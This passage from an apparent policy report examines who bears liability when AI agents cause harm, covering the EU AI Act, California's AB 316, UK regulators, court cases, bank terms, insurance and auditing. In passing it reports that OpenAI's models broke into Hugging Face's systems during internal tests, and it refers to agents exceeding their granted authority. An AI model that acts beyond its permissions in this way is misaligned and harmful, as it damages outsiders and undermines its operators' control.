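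Arba Kokalari of the centre-right, who led Parliament's work on the amendments that delayed parts of the AI Act, replied that the Act already provides a full rulebook. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, takes a similar view. The division doesn't follow party lines exactly, since Uuk names Axel Voss, from Kokalari's own group, among the members who see gaps in the law.

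Kokalari's reply doesn't address compensation. The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but it gives victims no right to damages. Van Sparrentak's comparison has a weakness too, since the revised Product Liability Directive already covers an AI product that sets fire to a house. But a business that loses money or data can't claim under the Directive, and a maker can defend itself by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Both limits could affect a claim by Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models broke into during internal tests.

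There is still a reasonable case for waiting. No court has applied the new Directive yet, so nobody knows how broadly courts will apply its presumptions, and a second set of rules would add costs and overlap with the Directive. The case for waiting is weakest for harm during testing, since a developer can harm people who have no contract with it and never chose to use its product.

### Rules against blaming the machine

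California's AB 316 bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* reproduces the provision as section 1714.46. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, announced the signing on 13 October 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

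AB 316 doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The claimant still has to win under the ordinary rules, which hold people responsible for harm caused by a lack of ordinary care (California Legislature, 2025). Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban on this defence "narrow but targeted", which seems right. A developer can't argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. These arguments are similar, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish them.

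In the United Kingdom, regulators rely on existing law. In April 2026 the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications, which make up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), warned that autonomous systems were blurring liability, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), explains how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a letter telling ministers what the regulators expect of firms that sell such agents.

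The rule for businesses is clearer. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, guidance from the competition regulator (CMA) that Cooley (2026) dates to 9 March, makes a business responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. A shop whose agent wrongly refuses refunds therefore can't send its customers to the software company. A business that breaks consumer law faces fines of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

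Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a similar position at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, by Zweifel-Keegan, quotes him comparing an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it to. He thinks that talking about agents as if they were people is an attempt to shield companies from liability. He doesn't think new laws are needed yet and wants to enforce the existing ones first. The FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR over the summer's security incidents.

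OpenAI's choice of the task, the permissions and the containment is a better reason to hold it responsible than the comparison with a tool. That comparison has limits, because OpenAI didn't tell its models to break into Hugging Face. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) similarly argues that responsibility should follow those who designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence.

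Ferguson's remarks are not binding law, and victims can't sue under the FTC Act themselves. Hacking laws may not help them either. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that these laws are poorly suited to AI agents. The main federal one applies only if a person intentionally accessed a computer, which is hard to prove if nobody at the developer wanted the agent to do so. A negligence claim doesn't require proof of intent, so it may be the better option for a company in Hugging Face's position.

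### Two decided cases

Few courts have ruled on harm caused by agents as this report defines them. The two best-known decisions on related systems concern a chatbot and a driver-assistance system.

| | *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | *Benavides v. Tesla* |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by | Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, February 2024 | Federal jury in Miami, August 2025 |
| Harm | A passenger paid too much for flights | One person died and another was badly injured |
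| Legal basis | Negligent misrepresentation | Defective design and failure to warn |
| Division of fault | None | Tesla 33%, driver 67% |
| Compensation | C$650.88 | $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million |
| Other amounts | C$161.14 in interest and fees | $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla |

Jake Moffatt needed to travel after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot wrote that passengers could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after buying a ticket. Another page of the website, which the chatbot linked to, ruled out applying after the trip. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot, which a tribunal understood as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It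 also saw no reason why a passenger should have to check one part of the website against another.

Moffatt's loss was purely financial, so the case shows that a business can sometimes be liable in negligence for such losses when it gives a customer wrong information. But the tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind courts.

The Tesla case arose from a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The driver was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Tesla blamed the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator. The claimants argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and gave them too much confidence in it.

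The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and the rest to Tesla, which reduced the compensation Tesla owed by about $86 million. Punitive damages more than offset that reduction and brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. Courts in most of Europe could not have awarded punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, but Tesla had said after the trial that it would appeal, so the amount may not be final.

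Tesla maintained that it didn't have some of the car's data about the crash, but an expert working for the claimants later recovered it from the car's computer. Few claimants can afford such an expert, which is a good argument for disclosure rules like the EU's.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility before any crash happens, whereas a jury divides fault afterwards. To count as self-driving, a car must be authorised by the government and be able to drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The safety principles under the Act must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. Once a car is authorised, a company known as the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how it drives.

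The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who generally can't be prosecuted for speeding or dangerous driving while the car drives itself. They still have other duties, such as having insurance and making sure children wear seat belts. If the car signals them to take over, it must allow enough time to do so, and they become responsible again when that time runs out.

A separate 2018 law governs compensation. The insurer of a self-driving car pays the victims first and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. An injured cyclist therefore doesn't have to prove a software defect.

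The Act would not have protected the driver in the Tesla case, because a system that needs constant supervision can't be authorised as self-driving. But under the Act, companies that want to sell a car in which the driver may stop watching have to accept responsibility for the driving. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no evidence yet on how well it works.

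Office agents have no equivalent, and creating one would be hard. Regulators can describe what a careful driver does on a motorway, but the same office agent might pay bills and write code in a single day. Authorising an agent for one narrow task, such as paying invoices that match an order, would be more realistic.

### The overseer who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people near an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Public attention centred on their mistakes, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand before they had to take over in a confusing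 emergency. Melanie Fink, a scholar of EU law, has raised the same concern about the human oversight that Article 14 of the AI Act requires.

Htin's main example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with Herzberg's family. In Htin's view, the driver became a "liability sponge" for faults in the design.

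The investigators' findings support only part of this. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and had reduced the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver was easy to blame, but police concluded that a driver who was watching the road could have avoided the crash. The board named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

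Civil cases give overseers more protection than criminal ones. Claimants usually sue whoever can pay, and employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. If the invoice clerk approves a wrong payment, the supplier will claim from the company. The clerk is more likely to face a warning or dismissal, which courts and researchers may never see. Elish also selected her examples, so they show that the nearest person can be blamed, but not how often this happens.

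An overseer's mistake can still reduce what other parties pay, as the division of fault in the Tesla case shows. California's AB 316 also allows for this. A provider could argue that a clerk had approved the payment, even if the clerk had 200 approvals to get through that day. The EU's Product Liability Directive is stricter with manufacturers. A third party's mistake doesn't reduce their liability to the victim, and the foreseeable use of a product includes lapses caused by "a lack of concentration". The injured person's own fault can still reduce the award.

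An overseer's blame depends on what they could have done. The clerks who missed the false repair invoices had little to check them against. A clerk who approves a €7,500 payment without opening the invoice could have done more, and the log should record whether the invoice was opened. The company should examine its own choices first, because Anthropic's testers did poorly, which makes it hard for an employer to claim that missed errors were a surprise.

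### Developers, deployers or users

The argument for holding developers liable is that they train the model, see failures across many customers and can repair a fault for everyone at once. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that the remaining gaps in liability mainly concern developers. But a developer doesn't choose what each customer uses the model for. If the invoice company ignored the provider's advice and let the agent edit bank details, the developer could not have stopped it.

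Htin prefers negligence to strict liability for developers. He argues that strict liability would work like a tax on innovation, could stifle open-source development and is poorly suited to systems that keep changing. The EU's Directive answers some of these objections, since it exempts non-commercial open-source software and takes account of updates and learning after the sale. The effect on innovation is harder to judge, because harm that nobody could reasonably have prevented still costs money under negligence, and the victim pays.

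Htin would instead presume that a developer was negligent after an unexplained harm, unless the developer can show that it followed a recognised standard such as NIST's risk management framework. This would help victims who can't inspect the model. But a developer can follow every step of a management standard and still release an unreliable agent, so courts should also ask for test results from the kind of task that went wrong.

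Deployers decide whether to use an agent, what it can access and who monitors it. They also profit from it, and an outsider can usually identify them. The Air Canada decision and the British guidance both place responsibility on the deployer, which spares the customer from investigating a chain of software suppliers. The objection is that a deployer may pay for faults it couldn't detect. A small firm can't inspect a language model, and the provider's standard contract may leave it with no claim against anyone else. Htin proposes that deployers be responsible for their overseers' working conditions, including training for failures, and that developers and deployers share a duty to monitor the system and report problems.

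The case for holding users liable is the weakest. An employee who forwards an invoice to the agent has no control over its permissions or its model. Users should be liable for deliberate misuse, and perhaps for ignoring a clear warning. A private customer who gives a personal agent a bank login has made a riskier choice, but JPMorgan's position would also leave that customer with the loss when the agent itself was at fault.

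For harm to outsiders, it is probably best to let the victim claim from the deployer first and give the deployer a workable claim against the developer or provider whose product was at fault. Injured people should also be able to claim directly from the manufacturer, as the EU's Directive allows, because the deployer may have no money. Current law is weakest on the deployer's claim. If a faulty model update causes the invoice agent to misdirect €7,500, the company has to pay its supplier again, and what it can recover from the provider depends almost entirely on their contract.

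## Sharing losses by contract and insurance

The invoice company should negotiate its right to recover losses from the agent provider before it signs, because the provider has little reason to offer better terms after a loss. Suppose the company pays the provider €60,000 a year. The table shows six terms it might ask for.

| Term | What it settles | Clause for the invoice agent | What standard terms may do instead |
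|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Which jobs the provider's promises cover | Paying existing suppliers, up to €10,000 at a time | Exclude financial decisions, which leaves the company with no claim at all |
| Warranty | What the provider promises about the product | At most 30 errors in a random sample of 3,000 payments | Promise access to the software "as is" |
| Indemnity | Who pays when an outsider makes a claim | The provider pays if a fault in its software caused the claim | Make the customer protect the provider |
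| Liability cap | The most that one side can owe the other | €600,000, the daily payment limit | Cap liability at a year's fees |
| Notice of model changes | How long the company has to test a new version | 20 working days, with the old version still running | Let the provider change the model at any time |
| Access to logs | Who can get the evidence | The provider keeps its logs for a year and hands them over within two working days | Promise nothing |

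The warranty allows more errors than the release test because an agent with an error rate of 0.5% fails that test about one time in ten. No sensible provider would promise to meet a standard that the agent would miss by chance about once a year. With a limit of 30 errors, an agent with a 0.5% error rate almost never breaches the warranty, while one with a 1.5% rate almost always does.

The cap on a supplier's liability often matters more than the supplier's other contractual promises. If a faulty update misdirects a full day's payments, totaling €600,000, and 70% is returned, the company loses €180,000. If the supplier's liability is capped at a year's fees of €60,000, the company can recover at most that amount from the supplier and bears at least the other €120,000.

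Some software companies offer much less than the terms in the table. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* quotes terms in which Docker disclaims liability for an AI agent's actions "regardless of whether such actions were authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable". Docker's customers must also defend it against outsiders' claims. Splunk accepts liability for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence, but customers appear to be responsible for claims that arise because they failed to apply the required human oversight. Under such a clause, a company could lose its claim against the vendor if a clerk approved payments without reading them. PromptArmor sells a service that tracks changes to vendors' terms and chose these examples itself, so they don't show how common such terms are.

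The company also needs permission from whoever runs the systems its agent logs in to. In March 2026 an American court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to Amazon accounts, even though the account holders had asked it to, because Amazon had not agreed. The case had reached an appeals court by June, according to Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

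### What a contract can't do to an outsider

An indemnity binds only the company and the provider. If €7,500 meant for a supplier went to a stranger, the company still owes the supplier. It pays the supplier first, then claims the money from the provider, and bears the loss itself if the provider has gone out of business.

According to an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, reported by Competition Policy International, such agreements don't bind regulators either, and courts may look closely at a disclaimer by a party that designed or controlled the agent. In a case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, a court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the software acted as the employers' agent. Workday could therefore be directly liable to applicants who had no contract with it.

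### JPMorgan's terms and American Express's offer

Banks have started to write terms for payments by their customers' agents. JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), in the version of 18 March, covers both consumer and business accounts. It defines an agent so broadly that almost any software acting for a customer qualifies, including software with no autonomy. For a customer who gives an agent access:

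- the bank treats the agent's instructions as if the customer had given them personally, and as evidence that the customer authorised them
- the bank has no duty to investigate whether an instruction is valid
- the customer must monitor the agent, and must be able to produce proof of having withdrawn its permission in time
- the customer is responsible if the agent misinterprets instructions, does something unintended or "exceeds the authority you gave it"

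If the invoice company's bank account were under these terms, the company would have no claim against the bank for any of its five wrong payments a day.

JPMorgan has a reasonable case, because the customer chose the agent and a bank that receives the right password can't easily tell who typed it. But while the agreement disclaims any duty to screen what agents do, it lets the bank hold any scheduled transfer for a fraud review and cut off an agent without notice.

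The clause may not hold against every customer. Under Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments from consumer accounts, a bank can be liable for unauthorised or incorrect transfers. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) asks whether a payment by an AI agent counts as authorised. JPMorgan's terms treat it as authorised, but the statute behind Regulation E doesn't let consumers sign away the rights it gives them. The agreement also preserves any legal duty the bank has to act in good faith and with reasonable care. Courts may seldom decide the question, because disputes go to individual arbitration if either side wants it, unless the customer opted out within 60 days or the claim is small. Regulation E doesn't protect businesses like the invoice company.

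In October 2026, JPMorgan went further and started blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). The next month, it blocked agents from shopping with card details that customers had given them, according to *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (PYMNTS, 2026). Citigroup doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions either. Bank of America is restricting them while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Wells Fargo has updated its terms to make customers responsible for their agents (PYMNTS, 2026, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*). California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses from agents to customers, according to *California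 Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026).

American Express has promised to cover some losses from AI agents' mistaken purchases. One of its executives, Luke Gebb, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that if a customer asks for green shoes and the agent buys red ones that can't be returned, the customer won't bear the cost. Under the conditions in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the agent must be registered with the company and must send it a record of the request that the cardholder has authenticated. The cardholder must also try to return the goods first. American Express may refuse a claim if nobody can verify the request, as with an order for the "best" shoes.

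It is not entirely clear how much of this protection is in force. American Express's page, from the spring of 2026, describes it as a future benefit, but Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* said in November that the company was the only card provider offering it. The first agent service to use American Express's new payment system is OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which requires cardholders to check the cart and confirm every purchase (Apetrei, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*). That probably leaves few errors to pay for, since cardholders can refuse a wrong item when they see it in the cart.

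The two companies' positions differ partly because they have different information. American Express would know which agent acted and what the customer had asked for, while JPMorgan knows neither when an agent logs in with the customer's password. The invoice agent's tokens, which name the payee and the amount, would give a bank a similar record, and the company could use that record to ask for better terms.

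### How liability affects care

Whoever pays for harm has a reason to prevent it. Suppose a provider's agent could cause €1 million of harm to outsiders (an invented figure), and the provider can choose how much to test the agent.

| Testing | Cost a year | Yearly chance of the harm | Expected harm | Testing plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 10% | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Basic | €20,000 | 3% | €30,000 | €50,000 |
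| Extended | €60,000 | 2% | €20,000 | €80,000 |

Basic testing is best for society because it has the lowest total of testing costs and expected harm. A provider that never has to pay for the harm would not test at all. Under strict liability it pays for all the harm, so it minimises the total and chooses basic testing. Under negligence it also chooses basic testing, provided the courts treat that as reasonable care, because spending €20,000 on testing frees it from an expected €100,000 in damages.

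The rules differ in who bears the remaining €30,000. Under negligence the victims do, so the provider may sell too many agents, as the economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980. If the agent earns €40,000 a year before testing costs, a provider liable only for negligence makes €20,000 and keeps selling. Under strict liability it would lose €10,000 and withdraw the agent. Withdrawal is the better outcome if the €40,000 is all the benefit the agent brings. If customers gain much more than they pay, strict liability could remove a useful product.

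Negligence also has the Hand formula's problem that a court may be unable to estimate how much testing was reasonable. Strict liability leaves that decision to the provider, which usually knows more than a judge, but the victim may then take less care. A deployer that could recover every wrong payment from the provider would have little incentive to pay clerks to check invoices, although reducing its recovery to reflect its own fault would restore some of that incentive.

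Strict liability therefore suits harm to outsiders, who can do little to protect themselves. The provider and the deployer can both prevent errors, so between them it makes more sense for each to pay for the failures it controls. The provider would pay for a faulty update, and the deployer for ignoring an alarm.

### The firm that can't pay

All of this assumes that the liable firm has enough money to pay for the harm. Suppose a small agent provider has €1 million in assets and a 1% yearly chance of causing €10 million of harm. The expected harm is 1% of €10 million, or €100,000 a year. But the firm can't lose more than it has, so its expected payment is 1% of €1 million, or €10,000 a year.

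Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A safeguard costing €30,000 a year that halved the chance of the harm would prevent €50,000 of expected harm. But under strict liability it would save the firm only €5,000, so the firm won't buy it. If the harm occurs, the victims get at most ten cents for each euro they lost.

Negligence does slightly better here. A firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so the safeguard would save it the full €10,000. It would therefore buy a safeguard costing €8,000, which it would reject under strict liability, but not one costing €30,000.

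A large company can create the same problem on purpose by running a risky agent through a subsidiary with few assets. The problem also limits the value of a contract, because an indemnity for €10 million from a firm with €1 million is worth at most €1 million. The invoice company should therefore ask for proof of the provider's insurance along with the indemnity.

### What insurers sell

Ordinary business insurance happens to cover some of an agent's mistakes. A crime insurance policy might pay for the 40 false repair invoices, because somebody defrauded the company, but probably not for a payment the agent sent to the wrong supplier by mistake. Many liability policies don't mention AI, so whether they cover it is open to dispute.

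Some insurers have started to settle that argument by excluding AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies that applies to practically any use of AI. The invoice company should therefore reread its policies at each renewal and ask the insurer in writing whether they cover the agent.

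Other insurers sell dedicated policies. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian startup, began selling cover, underwritten at Lloyd's of London, that pays legal costs and damages when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Such cover could help the invoice company if the agent's error rate rose from 0.5% to 1.5%, but it would not pay for the usual five errors a day, which both sides expect.

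The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup founded in part by former employees of Anthropic and METR, links insurance for AI agents to testing. Its standard, AIUC-1, sets requirements for agents on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An outside auditor checks the agent's controls, and the agent undergoes technical tests at least every quarter while its certificate is valid. The results help insurers decide whether to cover the agent and at what price. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced early in 2026 that it had obtained insurance for its voice agents this way.

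AIUC has advertised cover of up to $50 million and Armilla up to $25 million. These are the sellers' figures for maximum cover, and a typical policy may be much smaller. Insurers mostly quote premiums case by case, so there are few public prices to compare. AIUC says certification makes agents safer, but this needs support from insurance claims data, which will take years to build up. AIUC has mixed incentives, since it gains from certifying more customers, while the insurers behind the policies lose money if the tests are too easy.

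The invoice company shouldn't insure its everyday errors. They cost about €185,000 a year after 70% of the money is recovered, and an insurer would charge that amount plus its costs and profit. A policy that pays only for losses above €50,000 from a single cause would be cheaper and would cover most of the €180,000 lost on the bad day described earlier.

### Should insurance be compulsory?

Compulsory insurance could solve much of the judgment-proof problem. If the small provider had to insure the full €10 million, an accurate premium would be €100,000 a year plus the insurer's costs. If the €30,000 safeguard halved the premium, the provider would gain €20,000 by buying the safeguard. The victims would also get their €10 million.

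This works only if the insurer can check the safeguard and knows how much it reduces the risk. If every provider pays the same premium, an insured firm has even less reason to take care than an uninsured one, because it no longer risks its own €1 million. Requiring the firm to pay the first part of any loss helps, and so do regular tests like those in AIUC-1.

Insurers don't yet have the data to set accurate premiums for rare harm. If 300 insured firms go a year without a claim, an insurer can rule out only a yearly risk above about 1% per firm, by the same calculation as for error-free test invoices. The true risk could be 0.9% or 0.1%, so the fair premium for €10 million of cover could be €90,000 or €10,000. An insurer that overestimates the risk drives useful products off the market, and one that underestimates it may be unable to pay claims.

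Correlated losses are harder to insure than independent ones. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of a €10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, worth €100 million in total, and a year with more than 20 claims would occur less than once in 500 years. If all the firms use the same model and one bad update would harm them all, the insurer pays nothing in most years and €10 billion about once a century. The average yearly cost is the same, but few insurers could survive a €10 billion year. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that he thought the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses from one AI provider's mistake.

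American law requires each nuclear reactor operator to buy private insurance, and all operators must contribute to a shared fund if the damage from an accident exceeds that coverage. The law also caps total liability, so victims or taxpayers could bear any losses above the cap. AI developers could pool extreme losses in the same way. Each developer would then have a reason to monitor the others' safety, but a small firm would struggle to pay its share.

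A requirement to insure also lets insurers decide who may operate. If no insurer will cover an activity, the requirement in effect bans it. A ban may be right for an agent that controls a chemical plant, but it would be excessive for one that books meetings.

The case for compulsory insurance is strongest for an agent that can injure people or lose outsiders' money, does a narrow task often enough to produce claims data, and belongs to a firm that couldn't pay for the damage. A small startup's self-driving delivery robot fits that description. The invoice agent mostly doesn't, because its errors usually cost the company its own money, and the company can afford to pay its suppliers again. Insurance can pay only a small part of the losses from rare disasters that exceed the limit of any policy on sale, so governments would have to rely mainly on safety rules that apply before deployment.

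## Auditing whether the protocol is followed and works

An insurer pricing cover for the invoice agent, or a court asking whether the company took reasonable care, will want evidence from someone other than the people who run the agent. An audit can supply it by answering three separate questions:

- Does the written protocol meet the standard it is supposed to meet?
- Do people and software follow it?
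- Does it reduce harm?

A company can have a good protocol and staff who follow it and still lose nearly as much money as before. Suppose a standard requires a person to approve high-value payments, and a company meets it with a protocol that sends every payment above €2,000 to a clerk. According to the log, clerks opened all 5,000 large invoices last year and decided on each within four hours, so they follow the protocol. But if they notice only 14% of the wrong payments, the rate at which Anthropic's testers rejected dangerous commands, 21 or 22 of the year's 25 wrong large payments still go out. The 40 false repair invoices exposed a similar weakness, because everyone had followed the rules but the rules had a gap.

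### The audit, step by step

| Step | What the auditor does | At the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Fixes the system, the people and the period | The agent, the bank connection and the clerks, over the past 12 months |
| Criteria | Decides what counts as a pass before seeing any results | The protocol's own clauses, and clerks who catch at least 75% of planted errors |
| Access | Agrees in writing which records, people and systems are open | The log, the bank statements, and interviews without a manager present |
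| Document review | Compares the protocol with the standard and with the system as it runs | The protocol names a model version that the provider replaced in spring |
| Interviews | Asks people to show what they do | The duty clerk pauses a copy of the agent without help |
| Log sampling | Draws records at random and checks each one | 60 large payments |
| Live tests | Tries the stops and the permissions | A payment request for €10,001, and one cent to an account not on file |
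| Findings | Grades each failure by the harm it could cause | An unreviewed approval matters more than a missing job title |
| Correction | Retests after the company has repaired the fault | The company names a person and a date for each repair |
| Repetition | Audits again after a significant change | A new model version, tool or payment limit |

A company that controls an audit's scope can narrow it until the auditor finds nothing. If the scope includes the agent but leaves out the bank connection, nobody tests the software that enforces the limits. The auditor also has to set the pass criteria before seeing any results. Otherwise, if the clerks catch 30 of 50 planted errors, someone could claim that the target was 60%.

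Live tests should use the real bank connection where that is safe, since a test copy may have different permissions. The auditor warns the bank, then tries to send one cent to a stranger from the agent's own login. The connection should refuse the payment. If the payment goes through, the test has shown that the agent can pay strangers, and the company has lost one cent.

### What a sample can show

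Suppose clerks approve 5% of large payments without the required review. An auditor who checks 60 random approvals has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of these, since the chance of missing them all is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. If the true rate is only 1%, the chance of missing them all rises to 55%. A clean sample of 60 therefore supports the claim that fewer than about 5% of approvals lack a review. At 5,000 large payments a year, nearly 250 could still go unreviewed.

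One bad approval in the sample is consistent with a true rate of bad approvals anywhere from almost zero to about 9%. The auditor should therefore not dismiss it as an isolated mistake, but draw a larger sample before deciding how serious the problem is.

The calculation works only if the auditor draws the sample, because sixty files that the company picked as typical are not evidence about the rest. The log may be incomplete, so the auditor should also draw some payments from the bank statements and look for the matching approvals. If clerks skip reviews mostly at the end of the month, the auditor will find the problem faster with an additional sample from those days than with a larger sample from the whole year.

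Planted errors show whether a review is worth anything when it does take place. If clerks catch 30 of 50, the observed rate p is 0.6 and the number of trials n is 50. A common formula for the 95% interval, Wilson's, uses z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The result is roughly 46% to 72%. The clerks have failed the 75% criterion because the whole range is below it. If the criterion had been 70%, the auditor couldn't have been as confident that they had failed. Planting four times as many errors would halve the width of the range.

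But the clerks may be better or worse at noticing real errors than the ones the auditor thought of. To find out whether a control reduces harm, the company needs to compare payments with and without it. It could send a random half of each day's 980 small invoices to an AI reviewer and pay the other half as before. If the reviewer catches 60% of errors, then after 20 working days the company would expect about 20 wrong payments in the reviewed half and 49 in the other, a difference too large to be explained by chance. The company would find most of the errors within a few weeks from suppliers' account statements. Leaving half of the invoices unreviewed would cost about €3,000 after recoveries.

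Such a trial can't cover disasters, for which the company still has to rely on the design.

### Certificates, conformity assessments and safety cases

Companies can present three quite different kinds of evidence to outsiders.

| | Management-system certificate | EU conformity assessment | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an organisation manages its AI | Whether a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements | Whether a system is safe enough for a stated use |
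| Who judges | A certification body that the organisation hires | Usually the provider itself | Whoever must accept the risk, often a regulator |
| Timing | Yearly checks, with renewal after three years | Before sale, and again after a substantial modification | Before use, and whenever the evidence changes |
| Typical weakness | The organisation can manage a poor agent tidily | The provider marks its own work | The author may argue for a conclusion already reached |

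ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI. Certifiers first read the organisation's documents, then check whether staff follow them. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, including competence in AI. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, an investment research report, lists Anthropic, UiPath and Microsoft (for its Copilot products) among the companies seeking certification.

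The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate. The invoice company could probably get a certificate for an agent that gets 5% of payments wrong, if it had assessed and accepted that risk and kept records. The certificate would still be some evidence that somebody is in charge and that the company looks for problems. It may cover only one product or department, so customers should check its scope. AIUC-1, the standard linked to insurance, goes further by requiring regular technical tests of the agent itself.

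The EU's conformity assessment covers a particular system, and providers must complete it before they sell that system for a high-risk use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples of such uses. Providers of both can assess their own systems. Outside bodies mainly assess biometric systems and products such as medical devices, which already need approval under other laws.

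A provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create that presumption, and most of the European standards were still unfinished in early 2026. Nannini and colleagues reported in April that only the draft on quality management had completed its public enquiry. The drafts on risk management, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, data and bias were at earlier stages. The European standards bodies aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026, and planned to save time by publishing six of the most delayed drafts straight after a successful enquiry vote.

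Finished standards may not solve the problem for agents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. The provider assessed the agent at one point in time and can't tell whether it has since changed enough to require a new assessment. Providers can reduce this problem by keeping the model version fixed and restricting what the agent remembers between tasks, though this makes the agent somewhat less useful.

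The invoice company's safety case might include this strand:

- Claim: the agent can't pay anyone who isn't a supplier.
- Argument: every payment passes through the bank connection, which accepts only accounts on file.
- Evidence: nightly tests, the auditor's one-cent payment, and a list of every key that opens the bank account.
- Assumptions: the list is complete, and the accounts on file belong to the suppliers.

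The auditor's job is to look for anything that would defeat the argument, such as a forgotten key or a fraudster who persuades two purchasing employees to change an account number. A count of successful tests would not reveal either problem.

McDermid, writing for the University of York, argues that the case for a system's safety must be stronger when people have less direct control over it. If an automatic off switch replaces a person, the developer must show that the switch detects trouble in time and that switching off is safe. If the machine has to keep running until it reaches a safe state, the developer must show that it can do so while some parts are failing. Regulators often decide whether to accept such a case, and McDermid adds that they need the knowledge to judge it.

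People can also write a safety case without seriously examining whether the system is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and that the independent adviser had not checked their work properly.

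### How vehicle approval combines these methods

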